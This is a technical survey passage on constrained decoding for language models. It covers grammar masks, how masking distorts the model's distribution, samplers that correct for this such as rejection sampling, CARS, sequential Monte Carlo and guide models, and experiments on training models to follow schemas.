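The work exposed an error in the published design, which allowed the end token in the starting state of the lexer's automaton so that the lexer could handle an empty text. For the rule `(ab)*a`, which accepts "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, the automaton returns to its starting state after reading "ab". The design therefore also allowed the output to stop at "ab", in the middle of a symbol. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate starting state that the automaton never re-enters.

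The theorem requires every character to also be a token of its own, which rules out the dead end described above. It also requires a lexer and parser with no dead states, and a whitespace character that ends any symbol and that the parser ignores. The whitespace condition makes the table finite, because the program can assume that it could always separate one symbol from the next. Languages in which whitespace carries meaning, such as Python and YAML, may not meet this condition. The proof starts from a finished lexer and parser, so it doesn't cover mistakes in translating a schema into them.

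### Equivalent grammars with different costs

Alpay and Senturk prove that different grammars describing the same set of strings always produce the same masks, because a mask depends only on which strings are valid. The choice of grammar therefore does not affect output probabilities, but it can greatly affect how much computation the masks require.

One of their examples is the language of $n$ "a"s followed by $n$ "b"s. A grammar with one recursive rule compiles into a pushdown automaton with 8 control states. Adding a redundant second rule raises the number to 15.

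The gap can also grow with the length of the text. Consider two grammars that accept any string of "a"s and "b"s:

```
Grammar 1:  S → a S | b S | (nothing)
Grammar 2:  T → S | (nothing)      S → S S | a | b
```

Grammar 1 gives each string only one parse, which takes off one letter at a time. Grammar 2 allows a string to be split at any point, and each part to be split again, so a string of 10 letters has 4,862 parses. A program that tracks every possible split must record $t(t-1)/2$ new ones when it reads letter $t$. That is 499,500 for the thousandth letter, and about 167 million in total for a string of 1,000 letters. With Grammar 1, the work per letter stays constant.

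Alpay and Senturk prove that this quadratic growth is unavoidable for any program that stores all parses in a form it can list efficiently, but a masking program doesn't need to store them that way. This language always permits every token made of these letters, so a program that detected this could skip the parsing. The risk lies in general-purpose parsers and carelessly written grammars, and a grammar's author can often avoid it by writing repetition in the style of Grammar 1.

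### Why masking cannot hurt a permitted answer

Many developers worry that masking makes a model's answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that, under certain conditions, it can't. Fix the prompt and any reasoning that the model has already written, and let the correct answer be the token sequence $y^* = (s_1,\dots,s_T)$. If the mask permits this answer, its probability under masking is

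$$q(y^*)=\frac{p(y^*)}{m_1 m_2\cdots m_T}\ \ge\ p(y^*)$$

where $m_t$ is the permitted mass just before token $s_t$. Masking divides the probability of each token in the answer by the permitted mass at that step. No permitted mass is greater than 1, so the probability of the answer can't fall. It rises as soon as the mask removes any token with positive probability along the way.

Suppose a model writes the correct calendar object with probability 0.40. It starts with something other than a brace 30 percent of the time, and after `"date":` it writes something other than a quotation mark 10 percent of the time. A mask that removes only these errors raises the probability of the correct object to 0.40/(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.63.

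A mask that contains more information about the answer can raise the probability further. If the answer to a mathematics problem must be a whole number between 0 and 999, a mask can exclude all other values as well as other formats. Nguyen and colleagues call this a validity constraint, as opposed to one that only fixes the format.

The theorem is about sampling, but a similar argument works for greedy decoding. If the model's unmasked greedy output is correct and permitted, each of its tokens is the most likely at its step, and masking other tokens doesn't change that.

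The mask must permit the correct answer, and this condition can fail if, for instance, a list of labels lacks the right one. It can also fail through tokenization. The theorem applies to a particular sequence of tokens, and a mask that forbids bridge tokens may permit the text of the answer but exclude the token sequence the model would normally use to write it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a method minimally invasive if it can still generate every valid output that the unmasked model can. Masks built with the transducer of Koo and colleagues meet this standard because they keep every way of dividing a valid string into tokens.

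The prompt and the reasoning must also stay the same. If a developer adds a request for JSON to the prompt when turning on the mask, the model's distribution changes before the mask has any effect, and the theorem doesn't cover that change. Nguyen and colleagues also show that no general result holds when the mask applies to the reasoning itself. A mask that excludes every line of reasoning leading to the correct answer reduces accuracy to zero, and one that permits only correct reasoning with correct answers raises it to 100 percent. Most masks exclude some good reasoning and some bad, so accuracy can rise or fall. If the reasoning and answer are treated as one sequence, the same algebra shows that masking can't lower the probability of any correct sequence it permits, so accuracy can fall only if the mask excludes correct sequences.

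### How masking distorts the target distribution

The theorem compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, in which every invalid output counts as wrong. Matching the target distribution is a different standard that requires preserving the model's relative odds among valid outputs, which masking often fails to do.

Suppose a model writes two letters, and only "aa" and "ba" are valid. The first letter is "a" or "b" with probability 0.5 each. The second letter is "a" with probability 0.99 after "a" and 0.01 after "b"; otherwise it is "b". Both first letters can lead to a valid output, so the mask removes nothing at the first step. At the second step, it forces an "a".

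| Output | Unmasked model | Masking | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aa" | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| "ba" | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| "ab" or "bb" (invalid) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The no-harm theorem holds here. If "aa" is the correct answer, masking raises its probability from 0.495 to 0.5, and if "ba" is correct, masking raises its probability from 0.005 to 0.5. But masking makes the two answers equally likely, while the target distribution keeps the model's original 99-to-1 ratio of "aa" to "ba".

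Masking gives the probability of invalid outputs to the valid outputs that begin in the same way, so "ba" receives the 0.495 that belonged to "bb". The target distribution instead divides the probability of every valid output by the acceptance rate of 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is 0.69 for the target and 2.31 for masking, so 1.61 of masking's distortion is unnecessary (the figures are rounded).

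If "aa" is the right answer, masking is slightly better than one unmasked attempt but much worse than rejection sampling. Rejection sampling would return "aa" 99 percent of the time and need two attempts on average. Proving that masking does no harm therefore doesn't show that it is the best way to enforce the rule.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, in which masking moves all the probability of the invalid strings to a single valid one. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The valid strings are "00000" and the 16 strings that start with 1. The target distribution gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking gives "00000" a probability of 1/2, because once the first digit is 0, the mask allows only 0s. Each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32, the same as without the mask.

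The cause is that a mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, without considering how likely the model is to write one. Let $h(wv)$ be the probability that the unmasked model, having written the text $w$ and then the token $v$, goes on to produce a valid output. The next-token probabilities of the target distribution are

$$g(v\mid w)=\frac{p(v\mid w)\,h(wv)}{\sum_{u\in A(w)}p(u\mid w)\,h(wu)}$$

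Masking leaves out $h$. In the two-letter example, $h$ is 0.99 after "a" and 0.01 after "b", but masking treats the letters as if $h$ were equal for both. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches the target at a given step exactly when $h$ is the same for every permitted token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result and credits a 2024 paper on grammar-aligned decoding with first observing that masking distorts the distribution.

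Alpay and Senturk also show that the divergence from the target at any one step is at most $\log(h_{\max}/h_{\min})$, where $h_{\max}$ and $h_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values of $h$ among the permitted tokens. This suggests that masking works best on a model that already tends to follow the rule. If every permitted token leads to a valid output at least 99 percent of the time, the divergence at that step is at most about 0.01. A clear prompt can therefore reduce both the need for a mask and the divergence it causes.

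The distortion is worse when the rule conflicts with what the model is about to write. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. Under this rule, a model could write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask then forbids the obvious next letters, "age", and the model has to continue from a word that makes no sense. A program can use the tiny permitted mass $m(w)$ at this point as a warning sign, but "mortg" is already in the text.

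Nie and colleagues measured the gap with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outputs. The distance between masking and the target ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, and was 0.996 for strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The JSON results are closer to ordinary use. The bracket result is an extreme case because, without a mask, the model had only about a one in 10 million chance of writing a valid string. Its relative odds among such unlikely outputs may not be worth preserving.

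Speculative decoding, a common method of speeding up models, has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects in a way that preserves the large model's distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that when the usual masks are added, this procedure preserves the masked distribution, including the distortion that masking causes.

Correcting the distortion exactly would require the value of $h$ for each permitted token. Nie and colleagues prove that computing $h$ is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even if the model chooses each token independently of the text before it. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle like those in the theorem of Kim and colleagues. For rules with a short list of valid outputs, a program can calculate $h$ directly by adding up the probabilities of the outputs that remain possible.

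## Algorithms for sampling compliant outputs without distorting the model

Masking distorts the model's odds because it ignores $h$, the chance that the unmasked model would go on to finish a valid output. The exact rule multiplies the model's probability for each token by this chance and rescales. The sum used for rescaling equals $h(w)$, the chance of finishing validly from the current text, so

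$$g(v\mid w)=p(v\mid w)\,\frac{h(wv)}{h(w)}$$

A program that applied this rule at every step would sample from the target distribution. Each numerator $h(wv)$ is also the next step's denominator, so when the step probabilities are multiplied, only the last numerator and the first denominator don't cancel. The last numerator is $b(y)$, because a finished output either passes or fails, and the first denominator is the acceptance rate $Z$. The probability of producing $y$ is therefore $a(y)b(y)/Z$. In the earlier example with the valid outputs "aa" and "ba", the first letter is "a" with probability 0.5 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.99.

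Computing $h$ exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are $10^{100}$ possible continuations. N-gram models allow a shortcut because they have a finite number of states. But Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that a neural model's prediction depends on every earlier token, so the sum doesn't break into smaller parts.

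The difficulty remains even when the rule is simple. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that must end with "in the park". A small automaton can check this, but the chance of reaching that ending depends on everything the model might write before it. Practical algorithms therefore either do without $h$ or estimate it.

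### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling doesn't need $h$, because it tests only finished outputs. It is exact for any model and any rule, but it takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is 1,000 at an acceptance rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, there is a 37 percent chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail, and reaching a 99 percent chance of success takes about 4,600. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't distort the outputs that pass, but it leaves some requests without an answer.

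Such low rates do occur. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write test files for the SQLite database engine. Only 2 of 500 outputs matched the required grammar, or about one valid file per 250 attempts.

### Learning from earlier outputs

Park and colleagues introduced the term grammar-aligned decoding for the problem of following a grammar without changing the model's relative odds. To illustrate the problem, they asked the model Mixtral for a binary string that ends in 1, and it wrote one about 90 percent of the time. When they masked its output with the 17-string grammar described earlier, in which "00000" is the only valid string that starts with 0, only 30 percent of the strings ended in 1.

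Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, begins as ordinary masking, with an estimate of $h = 1$ for every permitted token. As it generates an output, it records how much probability the mask removes at each step. It then works backwards through the output, lowering the estimates to account for these losses, and uses the new estimates in the exact rule to generate the next output. They prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of outputs grows.

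In the two-letter example, suppose the first output is "ba". The mask removed 0.99 of the probability after "b", so ASAp lowers its estimate for "b" to 0.01. The next output is "aa" with a probability of 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99. If the first output is instead "aa", the estimate for "a" falls to 0.99 while the estimate for "b" stays at 1, and the probability of "aa" drops from 0.5 to 0.497. ASAp's output distribution can therefore move away from the target before approaching it.

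Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 30 program-writing problems and 6 sentence-parsing problems, generating 2,000 outputs for each problem. ASAp came closer to the target distribution than masking did on most problems, though it often converged slowly. On one problem, ASAp produced the correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for masking. Masking did better on another, with 363 correct programs to ASAp's 69, because it happened to favour the most likely answer.

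*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains why ASAp can be slow. It has to encounter each kind of error before it can correct for it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the output's length. On a full SQL grammar, Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output. Their method, which trains a small correction model once in advance, took 3 to 4 seconds.

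*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the record of forbidden continuations but combines it with rejection sampling. Its algorithm, CARS, samples from the unmasked model with only the recorded dead ends removed, and discards the output if it is still invalid. This removes only invalid outputs, so the valid ones keep their relative probabilities, and every output CARS returns, including the first, follows the target distribution exactly.

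If the first draw in the two-letter example is "bb", CARS discards it and excludes it from future draws. The remaining outputs have a total probability of 0.505, of which 0.5 belongs to valid ones, so the acceptance rate rises from 50 to 99 percent. CARS also records every other token that was forbidden at each step of the draw. After the invalid sum "0++", for example, it removes more than 60 percent of the total probability, while an older method that records only the failed string removes about 9 percent.

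In a test that required 100 valid XML files, CARS needed 440 attempts, while ordinary rejection sampling had not finished after 2,000. The savings grow as CARS generates more outputs for the same prompt. If a calendar service receives a different message each time, CARS works like ordinary rejection sampling on the first attempt at each message and helps only on retries.

CARS also works poorly when violations can be detected only late in the output. If a rule requires a certain token at position 20, each failed attempt rules out only the 19-token sequence that led to it. When Parys and colleagues tested Qwen models on a demanding grammar for SQLite test files, with the grammar included in the prompt, no exact method produced 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts.

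### Weighting partial outputs

Another approach keeps masking and corrects its odds with weights. Let $M(y)$ be the product of the permitted masses on the way to the output $y$. Masking divides the model's probability for $y$ by $M(y)$, so, as *AdapTrack* (2025) shows, it changes the odds between two valid outputs in this way:

$$\frac{q(y)}{q(y')}=\frac{a(y)}{a(y')}\cdot\frac{M(y')}{M(y)}$$

Weighting each masked output by $M(y)$ reverses the change. In the two-letter example, the weights are 0.99 for "aa" and 0.01 for "ba". Masking produces the two equally often, so the weights restore the target's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

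The correction needs several outputs to choose from. A program that generates only one returns "aa" half the time, whatever the weight of that output. If it generates two and picks one in proportion to their weights, the probability of "aa" rises to 0.745, and with ten it rises to 0.986. The small remaining error comes mostly from the rare cases where few or none of the ten outputs are "aa".

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights before the outputs are finished. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe a loop with three steps:

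1. Extend each partial output by one masked token.
2. Multiply its weight by the permitted mass at that step.
3. Draw a new set of partial outputs in proportion to the weights, which copies some and drops others, and make the weights equal again.

In practice, the program takes the third step only when a few partial outputs hold most of the weight. A copy of a more promising sentence would then probably replace one stuck at "mortg" under the five-letter rule. Copying can't recover a good beginning that none of the partial outputs contains.

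Under mild conditions, the weighted outputs converge to the target distribution as their number grows. But Loula and colleagues note that, without the copying step, the number needed grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the masked distribution. A rough estimate is $e$ raised to that divergence, which is about 2 in the two-letter example and about 22,000 for a divergence of 10. Copying and dropping can reduce this number, but developers have no general rule for predicting how many partial outputs are enough.

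The weights add almost no computation when the program already has a full mask, since the permitted mass is a by-product. Some checkers are too slow to test more than 100,000 tokens at every step. For these, Lipkin and colleagues replace the mask with rejection sampling on single tokens. The program draws a token, tests it, and removes it from the next draw if it fails. Once a token passes, the program uses it to extend the text. It then continues drawing until a token passes again, only to estimate the permitted mass:

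$$\hat m=\frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

Here $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and $n$ is the number of failures in both rounds. After "b" in the two-letter example, the estimate is 0.005 in 99 percent of cases and 0.5 or 1 in the rest. Its average is exactly the true value of 0.01. Sequential Monte Carlo still converges with such estimates, because its weights only have to be right on average.

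Loula and colleagues tested the weights alone on a task that turns questions into SQL queries. With ten outputs, the weights raised accuracy from 55.9 percent under masking to 59.7 percent. Adding the copying step did not raise accuracy further on this task. The framework can also use slower checks on meaning, such as running an unfinished program.

### Revising a valid output

Markov chain methods start from one valid output and revise it repeatedly. In the algorithm of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the program generates an output with masking, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest, again with masking. It then moves from the old output $y$ to the new output $y'$ with probability

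$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{a(y')\,r(y\mid y')}{a(y)\,r(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

where $r(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. Otherwise it keeps $y$. The formula compares two outputs, so the unknown acceptance rate $Z$ cancels.

If the program always cuts at the beginning, the fraction reduces to $M(y')/M(y)$, the ratio of the two weights. A proposal to replace "ba" with "aa" then always succeeds, and the reverse succeeds with probability 1/99. Masking gives the two strings equal odds at the start, and the probability of "aa" rises to 0.975 after five steps and 0.9896 after ten.

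Every intermediate output is valid, so the program can stop at any time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the process converges to the target distribution as long as the cut can fall at the beginning, which makes every valid output reachable. The proof doesn't specify how many steps are enough, and each step may require the model to generate an entire new output. The process is slow when masking rarely proposes the outputs that the target favours.

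On problems from the study by Park and colleagues, ten steps reduced the estimated divergence by factors of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, depending on how the program chose the cut. Compared with ten rounds of ASAp, the factors were 4.0 to 8.7. Starting over each time worked best, even though it kept nothing from the previous output.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tested the methods on fuzzing, which looks for software bugs by running a program on many altered versions of some initial inputs. Varied initial inputs help because they reach different parts of the code. The researchers generated 100 inputs with each method and ran the fuzzer five times for an hour each. For SQLite, inputs from ten-step chains reached up to 33.7 percent of the code's branches, compared with 28.3 percent for masking and 29.9 percent for ASAp.

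Of the three ways of choosing the cut, however, the one that stayed furthest from the target reached the most branches. In a similar test on XML by Parys and colleagues, inputs from CARS reached about 7,985 lines of code, compared with 7,965 for those from a Markov chain and 7,115 for those from masking. Correcting most of masking's distortion increased the number of lines reached, but exact sampling added few more.

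Parys and colleagues also compared all these families on 1,034 questions from Spider, a benchmark for writing SQL queries, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the weighted sampler, they used Lipkin and colleagues' method.

| Method | Correct queries | Outputs generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Weighted sampling, ten partial outputs | 56.7% | 10 |
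| Markov chain, ten steps | 56.9% | 10 |

All four corrected methods beat masking by at least 4 points, but their scores are too close to rank because results varied by 1.3 to 1.5 points between runs. About half of the model's outputs already followed the grammar, so simple retrying produced exact samples in about two attempts per question. A developer has little reason to use a more complicated algorithm at this acceptance rate. Weighted sampling and Markov chains become more useful when valid outputs are too rare for retrying.

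### Guide models that estimate the future

A guide model is a second model, trained in advance to estimate $h$. FUDGE, an early example, trains a neural classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will satisfy the rule. The program multiplies the main model's next-token probabilities by these predictions and rescales the results. Zhang and colleagues point out that such classifiers don't guarantee compliance and that each new rule requires a new classifier. FUDGE therefore avoids fine-tuning a large model for each task but still requires training a small one.

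GeLaTo and its successor Ctrl-G instead use a hidden Markov model, an older kind of language model that moves between a fixed number of hidden states and produces one token from each. What it writes next depends only on its current hidden state, which allows the shortcut that a neural model lacks. Developers train it to imitate the main model's outputs. If an automaton describes the rule, Ctrl-G can compute the guide's chance of a valid ending from every combination of hidden state $z$ and automaton state $s$:

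$$H_t(z,s)=\sum_{z'}T(z'\mid z)\sum_v E(v\mid z')\,H_{t+1}(z',s_v)$$

$T(z'\mid z)$ is the probability of moving from hidden state $z$ to $z'$, $E(v\mid z')$ is the probability of producing token $v$ there, and $s_v$ is the automaton's state after that token. The program works backwards from the length limit, where $H$ is 1 for states that satisfy the rule and 0 for all others.

For $n$ tokens, an automaton with $m$ connections between states and a guide with $h$ hidden states (not the chance $h$ above), the computation grows in proportion to $nmh^2$. The same guide works without new training for any rule that an automaton can express, whereas GeLaTo handles only required keywords.

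Ctrl-G never breaks the rule, because the estimate is zero when no valid ending fits within the length limit. On CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for sentences containing three to five given concepts, all outputs from Ctrl-G and GeLaTo contained every concept, compared with 47 percent of outputs from FUDGE. All three methods guided a GPT2-large model.

Compliant outputs follow the target distribution only if the guide's estimates match the main model's true chances. If a guide put the chances after "a" and "b" in the two-letter example at 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, the probability of "aa" would be 0.9, no matter how many outputs the program generated.

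*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) corrects such errors by using the guide inside sequential Monte Carlo. The guide proposes tokens, and the weights account for the difference between its proposals and the target distribution. With a poor guide, the method needs more partial outputs, but they still converge to the same distribution.

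The test used 1,000 requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to turn into JSON function calls, which are structured instructions to other software. Accuracy was 70.5 percent with four partial outputs and the largest guide, compared with 69.7 percent for ordinary masking with sixteen partial outputs. Ordinary masking also left about 5 percent of outputs invalid at the limit of 128 tokens, while masks that took the limit into account left none.

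The guide made generation 3 to 10 times slower per token, depending on the guide's size, whereas the masks alone added 8 to 10 percent. Needing fewer partial outputs therefore doesn't necessarily save time. Collecting the main model's outputs took about 2 hours on a graphics processor, and training a guide on them took up to 3 more. In principle, developers do this once per main model, but Dang and colleagues trained a separate guide for SQL on examples from that benchmark.

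With only one partial output, the weights have nothing to correct, and the guide lowered accuracy on SQL queries from 59.8 percent under masking to 56.2 percent. With four partial outputs, it raised accuracy from 65.4 to 67.9 percent.

### Exact steps in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. They predict a token for every blank, keep some of the predictions and repeat the process for the rest. Within one round, they choose the token at each position independently, so a mask on individual positions can't enforce a rule about the whole text. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but independent choices can combine them into "..".

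This independence also makes the exact rule practical within a round. If $p_i(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at position $i$, the chance of a valid ending depends only on the position and the automaton's state:

$$H_i(s)=\sum_v p_i(v)\,H_{i+1}(s_v)$$

This is the same calculation as in Ctrl-G, without the hidden states. The diffusion model's own predictions replace the guide, so no approximation is needed. The program computes the table backwards, then samples a complete valid text from the exact constrained distribution for that round. It also uses the constrained probabilities to decide which tokens to keep.

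A plain version of this calculation processes the positions one after another in every round, which more than doubled the running time in a test on 200 function-calling requests. Dang and Ermon reorganised it as a tree. The program first samples the automaton's state at the middle of the text, then fills in the two halves in parallel, dividing each in the same way. This reduced the extra time to 4 percent.

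On function-calling requests from real users, the method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when decoding always chose the likeliest tokens. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 69.0 percent, mainly because only 31.2 percent of the unconstrained outputs had followed the format. Accuracy changed little where format was not the main problem. On math word problems with likeliest-token decoding, it rose from 39.9 to 40.2 percent for Dream-7B and fell from 49.6 to 49.2 percent for LLaDA-8B.

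On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose from about 54 to 100 percent. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the automaton permitted only solutions, meaning correct calculations that ended in the target.

Sampling is exact within each round, but not for the model as a whole. The tokens kept in one round affect the model's later predictions, and the calculation leaves out how likely the later rounds would be to produce a valid text without the constraint. Dang and Ermon describe exact sampling from the whole model's constrained distribution as intractable, as it is for models that write from left to right. The guarantee also covers only rules that an automaton can express. When the automaton allows several routes to the same text, as theirs did for SQL, the program samples texts with more routes too often, so sampling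 is only approximate even within a single round.

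## Experiments and provider records on training for constraints

Fine-tuning can't reduce the probability of every violation to zero, but the proofs don't show how often a trained model breaks a rule in practice. OpenAI published early figures in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024), which announced its masking feature. The company had trained gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to follow complicated JSON schemas, and the model complied 93 percent of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark. With masking added, the same model scored 100 percent. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40 percent.

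These results are now mainly of historical interest, and OpenAI will shut the model down in January 2027. The two models differ in much more than schema training, so the training alone can't explain the rise from under 40 to 93 percent. The step from 93 to 100 percent is easier to interpret because only the mask changed.

A 93 percent rate is low for a program that calls the model repeatedly. If a task needs 20 calls and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 comply is

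$$0.93^{20}\approx 0.23$$

or about 23 percent. For all 20 to comply 99 percent of the time, each call would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time. In practice, failures may cluster on difficult schemas. A program with an easy schema might then never fail, while one with a hard schema fails on most calls.

### Compliance before and after training

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a more detailed comparison in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema library, removed the unusable ones, and kept about 37,000 for training and 3,746 for testing. The schemas average about 36,000 characters, so they are far harder than the three-field calendar object.

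Their test has three parts. In the first, the model writes any JSON object that fits a given schema. In the second, a field's description adds a rule in plain English, such as requiring a strong password. In the third, the model copies a string full of special characters into a field, where one missing backslash can make the whole object unreadable.

Imitation training needs valid example objects, but neither automatic generators nor prompted models produced good ones for complex schemas at scale. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own objects and a validator scores them. A pass-or-fail score provides little guidance when most attempts fail, so their validator gives partial credit based on the share of correct tokens. The model also learns to explain its choices in comments inside the object, and the validator ignores these comments.

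In *DACA-GRPO*, Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. They took moderately difficult schemas from GitHub, had GPT-5 write three scenarios with matching objects for each schema, and kept only the objects that fitted the schema. Their reward combined schema validity with points for correct content and for marking the output as JSON.

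| Model and study | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Lu and colleagues | 28.51% | 56.48% | 72.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Lu and colleagues | 36.45% | 60.59% | 79.67% |
| LLaDA-8B, Monsefi and colleagues | 60.55% | not tested | 72.57% |

The last figure comes from the strongest of the existing training methods. Monsefi and colleagues raised it to 85.71 percent by improving how the training program estimates an output's probability. Their method hides one group of tokens at a time so that the diffusion model can use the rest as context, whereas existing methods hide the whole output and have the model predict each token separately. The 85.71 percent is the best result from several settings, so it probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

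Training helped a great deal in both studies, but at least one output in seven still broke the rule. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding in the first study, so the trained model must have given a wrong token the highest probability in each failed object. These failures therefore don't come from the softmax's small leftover probabilities, and more training might correct them.

Compliance also depends on how difficult the schemas are. On an older benchmark with shallow schemas, LLaDA-8B complied 88 to 96 percent of the time before any training and nearly 100 percent after reinforcement learning.

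Training can also teach a model rules that a mask would not enforce. Software that turns a schema into a grammar normally ignores rules that appear only in a field's description. On the part of the test that covers these rules, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 33.07 to 78.67 percent.

Some of the improvement may come from reasoning. In shorter runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised compliance from 28.51 to 31.15 percent. Adding partial credit brought it to 35.59 percent, and adding the explanatory comments instead brought it to 44.89 percent.

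Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn manufacturing records into JSON. They used reinforcement learning, then had the model imitate worked examples. On 6,500 test records, the model filled an average of 62.41 percent of fields correctly, compared with 42.88 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.43 percent for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

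This score measures the content of the fields, not schema validity, and the study has no score for the base model before training. The results are evidence that a small tuned model can beat much larger general models from early 2025 on a narrow task, but they don't show how many violations the training removed.

### Why a good average leaves bad cases

Most training minimises an average over many examples, and a model can achieve a good average while failing badly on a few kinds of input. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Beyond Average Safety*. If training keeps the average violation at or below $\mu$, then for any threshold $\tau$ greater than $\mu$, a share $\alpha$ of inputs can still have violations larger than $\tau$, as long as $\alpha\tau<\mu$. For example, an average of 0.1 is compatible with violations above 2 on 4 percent of inputs and none on the rest.

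Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, tested whether separate limits for each training example would help. A standard way to train under an average limit is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell_0(i)+\lambda\,(\ell(i)-\varepsilon)\Big]$$

where $\ell_0(i)$ is the ordinary training loss on example $i$, $\ell(i)$ measures how far the model is from following the rule there, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The single weight $\lambda$ applies to every example, so easy examples that are well within the limit can compensate for hard ones that exceed it.

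Hounie and colleagues give each example its own weight $\lambda_i$, which rises for as long as that example exceeds the limit. They also add a squared penalty, which makes the method work better with neural networks. Another variant relaxes the limit for individual examples but penalizes the relaxation, so that a few examples that can't meet the limit don't dominate training.

They compared the methods on the average loss among the worst 5 percent of test examples:

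| Task | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Choosing whether to call a tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The scales differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On the ranking task, tightening the average limit or increasing the fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged.

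In the safety test, the model with separate limits refused every unsafe request in a held-out set. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent, compared with 9 percent for other methods that reached the same refusal rate. On a second set of prompts, a classifier judged only 96 percent of its responses harmless. The individual weights exist only for training examples, and Hounie and colleagues don't prove a limit on violations for new inputs. They tested only models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

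Entesari and Fazlyab instead use a chance constraint, which limits the share of examples that get worse by more than a set amount. The count of such examples changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for ordinary training, so they replace it with an upper estimate that is smooth enough. At each training step, their program checks whether the planned change would push this estimate towards its limit too quickly and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents this.

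They tested the method by fine-tuning models on ordinary tasks after replacing some of the training data with harmful answers. At the highest proportion of harmful data, there were at most two ordinary examples for every harmful one. After training with the method on a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 34 percent of 700 harmful prompts, compared with 55 percent after standard fine-tuning and 35 percent before fine-tuning.

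The method prevents a model from getting worse, but it doesn't make a model that already violates the constraint comply. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 79 percent of the time before it was fine-tuned on the same task with the chance constraint, and 78 percent afterwards.

### Data, computing and testing

Fine-tuning needs examples or a reliable way to score outputs. Agarwal and colleagues used 20,000 examples for reinforcement learning and another 10,000 for imitation, all of them synthetic. Hounie and colleagues used about 12,000 examples for their safety task and 10,500 for tool calling. A developer with a working checker doesn't have to write correct answers by hand, but still needs realistic inputs.

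The computing cost can be modest. Agarwal and colleagues' reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, or 160 processor-hours, and the imitation stage took another 3 hours on one A100. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the two stages would cost about $500. Hounie and colleagues ran each experiment on a quarter of one B200 processor. These figures don't include failed runs, the search for good settings or staff time to prepare data.

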